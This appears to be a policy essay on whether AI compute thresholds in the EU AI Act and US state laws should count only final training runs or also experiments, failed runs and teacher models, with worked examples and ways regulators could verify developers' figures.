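Researchers established the relation between compute and capability by comparing training runs. Erben and colleagues reproduce a chart of 231 language models in which models trained with more compute predict text better. The chart plots only the compute used to train each model, and nobody has drawn a version that adds each developer's experiments.

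There is good reason to expect that a wide count, which includes experiments, would track capability less closely. Suppose two developers use the same recipe for a final run of 6 x 10^24 FLOP. One found the recipe through 5 x 10^24 FLOP of experiments, and the other read about it in a paper. Their models are equally capable, but a wide count gives 1.1 x 10^25 FLOP for the first and 6 x 10^24 for the second, so only the first is presumed to carry systemic risk.

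A narrow count misses how much experiments improve the final run, which is a real weakness and an argument for wide counting. If the new recipe halves the compute needed for a given result, the run of 6 x 10^24 FLOP performs like an older run of 1.2 x 10^25. But adding the experiments corrects for this only by luck. The total of 1.1 x 10^25 is close to that figure because the experiments happened to use 5 x 10^24. If the team had found the same recipe with a hundredth of that compute, the model would be just as good, but the wide count would be only 6.05 x 10^24.

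Legislators also couldn't fix the problem by counting everything and raising the threshold to match, because the share of compute used outside final runs varies too much between developers. Measured in energy or chip-hours, all the work behind the Noor models came to 1.26 times the final runs, while for Olmo 3 it came to 5.6 times. If the threshold for all work were 3 x 10^25 FLOP, a developer like Noor's could use 2.4 x 10^25 FLOP on a final run before crossing it, while one like Olmo 3's could use only 5.4 x 10^24.

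Compute is becoming a weaker predictor of capability, even for the work that everyone counts. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably built by training GPT-4o to reason at length. The extra training likely took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, yet the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose from 48% to 77% (o1 was also allowed to think for longer before answering). Epoch believes that spending the same compute on more pre-training would have changed almost nothing. A narrow total therefore already combines operations with very different effects, and one could argue that including a few more kinds should not matter.

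Experiments and failed runs matter because they would increase the error in a compute estimate. A regulator can at least measure what a stage of reinforcement learning did to a model by testing the model before and after. That test isn't possible for an ablation, which happens outside the model's own training, and Erben and colleagues doubt that anyone can convert an improvement from outside that training into an amount of compute.

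Their other reason for ignoring discarded branches is less convincing. They see such experiments as mainly advancing the field as a whole, like the earlier research that every new model draws on. That is true of the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its findings, but not of a company that keeps its training recipe secret and uses it to stay ahead.

### Would a narrow count invite gaming?

Casper and colleagues' main argument is that if a law exempts some kinds of work, developers who want to stay below the threshold will move compute into them. Their example is DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek improved the model by having it learn from R1, a stronger reasoning model, and the reported cost left out R1's training.

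The example shows how far a narrow figure can fall below the full cost, but it is weak evidence of gaming. No legal threshold was at stake, and DeepSeek didn't present the figure as a full cost. The example also concerns a teacher model, and the case for counting teachers is much stronger than for counting experiments.

A developer would probably gain little by moving work into discarded branches. It could train four versions of a model with 6 x 10^24 FLOP each, release the best, and report only 6 x 10^24 FLOP after using 2.4 x 10^25. But training results at a given size are predictable enough for developers to plan runs by extrapolation, so the best of four similar versions should be only slightly better than the average. A single run with four times the compute would be clearly better. The developer would have used more compute than the threshold to get a model whose capabilities are typical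 of models below it.

The same goes for sweeps and ablations. They help improve a model, but a developer can't move most of the model's training into them, because training works by changing weights and the weights from these runs are thrown away. Hiding compute in a run helps a developer only if the final model uses something from that run besides the lessons learned.

A teacher model passes on far more to the final model than a failed run or an ablation does. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 2 x 10^25 FLOP, keeps it private, and trains a smaller model with 5 x 10^24 FLOP to imitate it. The smaller model inherits much of the teacher's ability, yet under the EU's exclusion for parent models its total can stay near 5 x 10^24. According to Epoch AI, learning from a strong teacher can produce more capability per operation than ordinary pre-training, and Meta trained the smaller Llama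 4 models this way from a larger one called Behemoth. A legislator worried about gaming could therefore count the teacher's compute and still leave out failed runs and ablations.

Wide counts have loopholes too. If all the compute used on a project counts, a developer has a reason to run its experiments before the project officially begins and call them basic research. Casper and colleagues close some obvious loopholes by treating companies in a formal partnership as one developer and by counting services bought from outsiders, but it is still unclear how to treat basic research. A wide rule also depends on the boundary between one project and the next, which may exist only in a planning document, whereas checkpoints usually show where the final run is separate from everything else, which is the boundary a narrow rule needs.

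### What a wide count could discourage

A wide count can give a developer a reason not to restart a flawed run. Suppose a company plans a run of 9.5 x 10^24 FLOP and finds a bug about 9% of the way through, as Hugging Face did with SmolLM3. If it restarts, the wide total rises to about 1.04 x 10^25, and the company takes on the duties for models with systemic risk. If it patches the flawed run and continues, it stays below the threshold.

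Counting failed runs probably does little to discourage restarts. A restart already ties up a company's chips and delays its model by weeks, which will usually matter more than some extra paperwork. The laws also allow companies to cross the threshold, though doing so brings extra duties. Counting failed runs still creates a poor incentive, because a company that restarts to correct a mistake ends up with a higher count than one that doesn't, even though its model may be safer.

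Safety research is the more serious case. Casper and colleagues would exempt it only with a rigorous justification that an auditor can check, and the work must *only* reduce risks, which is a difficult condition to meet. An ablation that removes virology papers from the training data may show whether the model becomes less useful for making weapons. It also shows how much the papers help with ordinary biology, which the developer can use to build a better model. This experiment counts under a strict reading of the condition, as would many others that safety teams run, but a loose reading would let developers describe much of their data research as safety work.

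Companies have made a related complaint about the EU's cumulative total. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* (2025), an unsigned submission in the German parliament's register of lobbyists, warns that a developer just below 10^25 might avoid minor safety changes to a model to stay under the threshold. Those changes are fine-tuning whose results stay in the released weights, so even a narrow count would include them, and the complaint is about having a fixed threshold.

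A wide count would also burden developers that do research more than those that copy it. A developer that finds a better method would have to count its failed attempts, while a competitor that uses the published method would have none to count. Neither count comes near a legal threshold for a model the size of Olmo 3, but larger developers that share their results would face the same imbalance. A narrow count would avoid giving them a reason to do less research, or to keep it secret so that competitors must repeat it.

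### One experiment, three models

Many experiments inform several models, so a count that includes experiments needs a rule for dividing their compute among those models. Suppose a company uses 3 x 10^24 FLOP to study learning rates and applies the findings to three models. The final runs take 8.5 x 10^24, 4 x 10^24 and 1 x 10^24 FLOP, and the company releases the smallest model first. The table gives each model's total, in units of 10^24 FLOP.

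| How the study counts | Large model | Medium model | Small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8.5 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| In full for every model | 11.5 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| In equal shares | 9.5 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| In proportion to the final runs | 10.4 | 4.9 | 1.2 |
| In full for the first model released | 8.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The large model passes 10^25 under two of the four rules that count the study, even though the model and the study are the same in every row.

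Counting the study in full for every model is the simplest approach, and it follows from the definition in *Keep the Future Human*, which includes every computation that could have changed the result. It also keeps a model's total from depending on what else the company does. But the three totals would include 9 x 10^24 FLOP of research when the company performed only 3 x 10^24. The overcount grows with each new model, and the compute behind a finding that stays useful for ten years would be added to the total of every model trained in that time.

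Equal shares avoid the overcount but make the totals unstable. If the large model came first, its total would start at 11.5, because no other model had yet used the study. It would fall to 10.0 when the company trained a second model and to 9.5 after a third. The large model would drop below the threshold because of work on other models, and a company could arrange this deliberately by training a few small ones. Dividing the study in proportion to the final runs makes this harder, since a small model takes only a small share. But the company still can't know the right figure when it has to notify the Commission, because it may not have planned the later models yet.

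Casper and colleagues don't choose among such rules. They suggest that legislators might regulate a developer or a whole family of models, instead of each model separately, when the models differ only slightly. That would remove the need to divide the compute used for shared research, at least within the family.

### What an outsider could check

A rule is of little use if regulators can't check compliance. In the EU, providers must keep technical documentation that includes a model's training compute, training time and energy use, and the Commission can ask for it. Erben and colleagues examine how a regulator could use this and other evidence to check declared amounts and find unreported runs.

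The simplest check on a declared final run is to compare the compute estimates based on architecture, hardware and energy use. Estimates made in good faith can differ by a factor of two, but a gap of more than a factor of ten would suggest that something is wrong. A regulator could also test whether the model performs too well for the compute its provider reported. None of these checks would catch a careful fraud, because the provider supplies most of the inputs.

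Cloud companies are a more independent source. Their billing records already show which customers use which chips, so they could tell a regulator how much computing a developer had available. A customer that rents 10,000 H100 chips for a year and runs them at 40% utilisation performs about 1.2 x 10^26 FLOP, which is a rough ceiling on the training it could have done there. Erben and colleagues caution that a developer may own its data centres, belong to the same group as its cloud supplier or split work between suppliers, and that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. They suggest that the EU might start with a voluntary scheme, in which developers ask their suppliers for data to support their own figures.

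To find undeclared runs, regulators first need to know who could carry them out. Cloud companies could be required to identify their largest customers, as banks are under money-laundering rules, and regulators could map the biggest clusters from company announcements, chip sales or satellite images. The 2023 US order, since revoked, required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 FLOP per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that the order showed that such reporting is workable, but that nobody had tested how accurate it would be if a company were determined to cheat. Chips that log their own activity for inspectors could do better, but the technology isn't available yet, according to Erben and colleagues.

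This evidence is much less useful for telling whether a job was an experiment. From outside, a large failed run looks the same as a successful one, because both keep thousands of connected chips busy for weeks. They differ in whether anyone kept the weights. Small experiments are even harder to identify, since a cloud company could easily mistake an eight-chip trial like Hugging Face's for a customer service chatbot. The EU's exclusion for human lessons also depends on what a person learnt from the results, which no meter can measure. When an AI agent runs the experiments, there may be little evidence beyond the agent's own report.

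A narrow count, which covers only the training that led to the released model, is easier to verify than a wide count, which also includes experiments and failed runs. For a narrow count, a developer can show the series of checkpoints from random weights to the released model, with the data and hours used between each one and the next. A regulator can then check whether the improvement between checkpoints is plausible for the declared training, without classifying anything outside the series. For a wide count, the regulator has to establish that the list of experiments is complete. It can't confirm this from the cluster's total compute, because the same chips may also serve customers or train other models.

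Companies already say that tracing work to a model is difficult. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* calls it technically infeasible to isolate the compute used to generate the synthetic text that ends up in a training set. The claim comes from an interested party, and a developer can log its generation jobs from the start if the law requires it. But if the claim is even partly right, tracing thousands of experiments to the models they influenced would be harder than isolating that compute.

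Casper and colleagues propose an itemised report, modelled on financial accounts, in which the developer lists its activities and justifies every estimate and exemption. Under the EU guidelines, providers should already document their assumptions, but they can do that without listing what they left out, and an itemised report would make those omissions visible. If a developer reports that 1.5 x 10^24 FLOP went to an abandoned run with no surviving weights, an auditor can compare that entry with the logs and an employee can contradict it. EU law protects people who report such breaches.

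A law could require developers to disclose their experiments and still leave them out of the figure it compares with the threshold. Regulators would then learn how large the excluded work is. Developers would have to keep more records and might reveal trade secrets, since a breakdown by activity shows where a company is putting its effort. Erben and colleagues would limit the burden by letting providers certify that minor items together make up less than 20% of the total, without documenting each one unless the authority asks.

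### Alternatives to a wider count

If the concern behind a wide count is that large research programmes escape oversight, a law could address it more directly by setting a separate threshold for the developer, such as 10^26 operations a year on all research and development. The study in the table would then count once, and nobody would have to decide which model it belonged to. Epoch AI mentions regulating whole organisations as a way to depend less on exact definitions of compute.

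A developer threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover a company that trains a hundred unrelated models with 10^24 FLOP each, even though none is near the frontier, but would miss a newcomer that uses 9 x 10^25 FLOP in a single run. The total also wouldn't show which model to test, so a legislator would need a threshold for individual models as well. Someone would still have to separate the compute used for development from the compute used to serve customers, which is getting harder as developers train models on attempts and conversations that they generate with the same chips.

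The threshold could instead be in money. Casper and colleagues want separate limits for cost and compute, so that exceeding either triggers the law. Developers can use less compute by paying people to write text, or spend less money by generating it, so two limits are harder to avoid than one. Costs are also easier to audit when a developer buys services from a supplier that doesn't disclose its compute.

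Erben and colleagues see little advantage in a limit on the cost of training a model. They put the cost of 10^25 FLOP at about $7 million and note that computing gets cheaper by a factor of about 1.35 a year. After three years, $7 million would buy about 2.5 x 10^25 FLOP. They also say it isn't clear whether the cost of a model includes experiments or staff. New York's legislators faced the same problem when they wrote "the final training run" into their definition of compute cost. A limit on the developer's total spending would avoid this problem, though it would also count spending on idle chips.

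California already uses a $500 million revenue test to define large developers. Revenue appears in ordinary accounts, and the test works well for exempting small companies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert report, describes such exemptions as a common purpose of thresholds. But the test applies only to companies that have already met the compute definition, so it can't be used to decide whether a model at 7 x 10^25 operations exceeds the compute threshold when its experiments are added. Revenue alone would be a poor substitute for compute because it would cover a supermarket chain with a modest chatbot and miss a well-funded start-up that has trained a very powerful model but sold nothing yet.

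Regulators could also test what models can do. The Frontier Model Forum would prefer thresholds based more directly on capabilities, and treats compute as a stand-in until better measures are ready. Testing a model removes the accounting problem for that model. If the model can help someone attack a power grid, it doesn't matter whether the ability came from the final run, a teacher model or a data mixture found in a sweep.

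However, a developer can estimate compute before training starts but can't test a model until it exists. Test scores also change with the wording of the questions and the tools a model may use, and a developer can deliberately train a model to do badly. The lobby register submission proposes capability tests as an optional alternative to the compute threshold. If providers could choose, they would presumably pick whichever measure kept their model out of scope. Epoch AI and the Forum both describe a more limited role for compute, as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. Mistakes in the count would then be less serious, but the filter would still need a rule about experiments.

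The EU can partly correct for a threshold that misses capable models, because the Commission can designate models below 10^25. Erben and colleagues rely on this power when they defend compute thresholds against the criticism that small models keep getting better. The power applies equally to a model that owes its strength to excluded experiments, provided the Commission finds out about it. The definitions in California, New York and Illinois rest on compute alone, so a model excluded under the narrow reading remains outside them, however capable it is, unless the definition changes.
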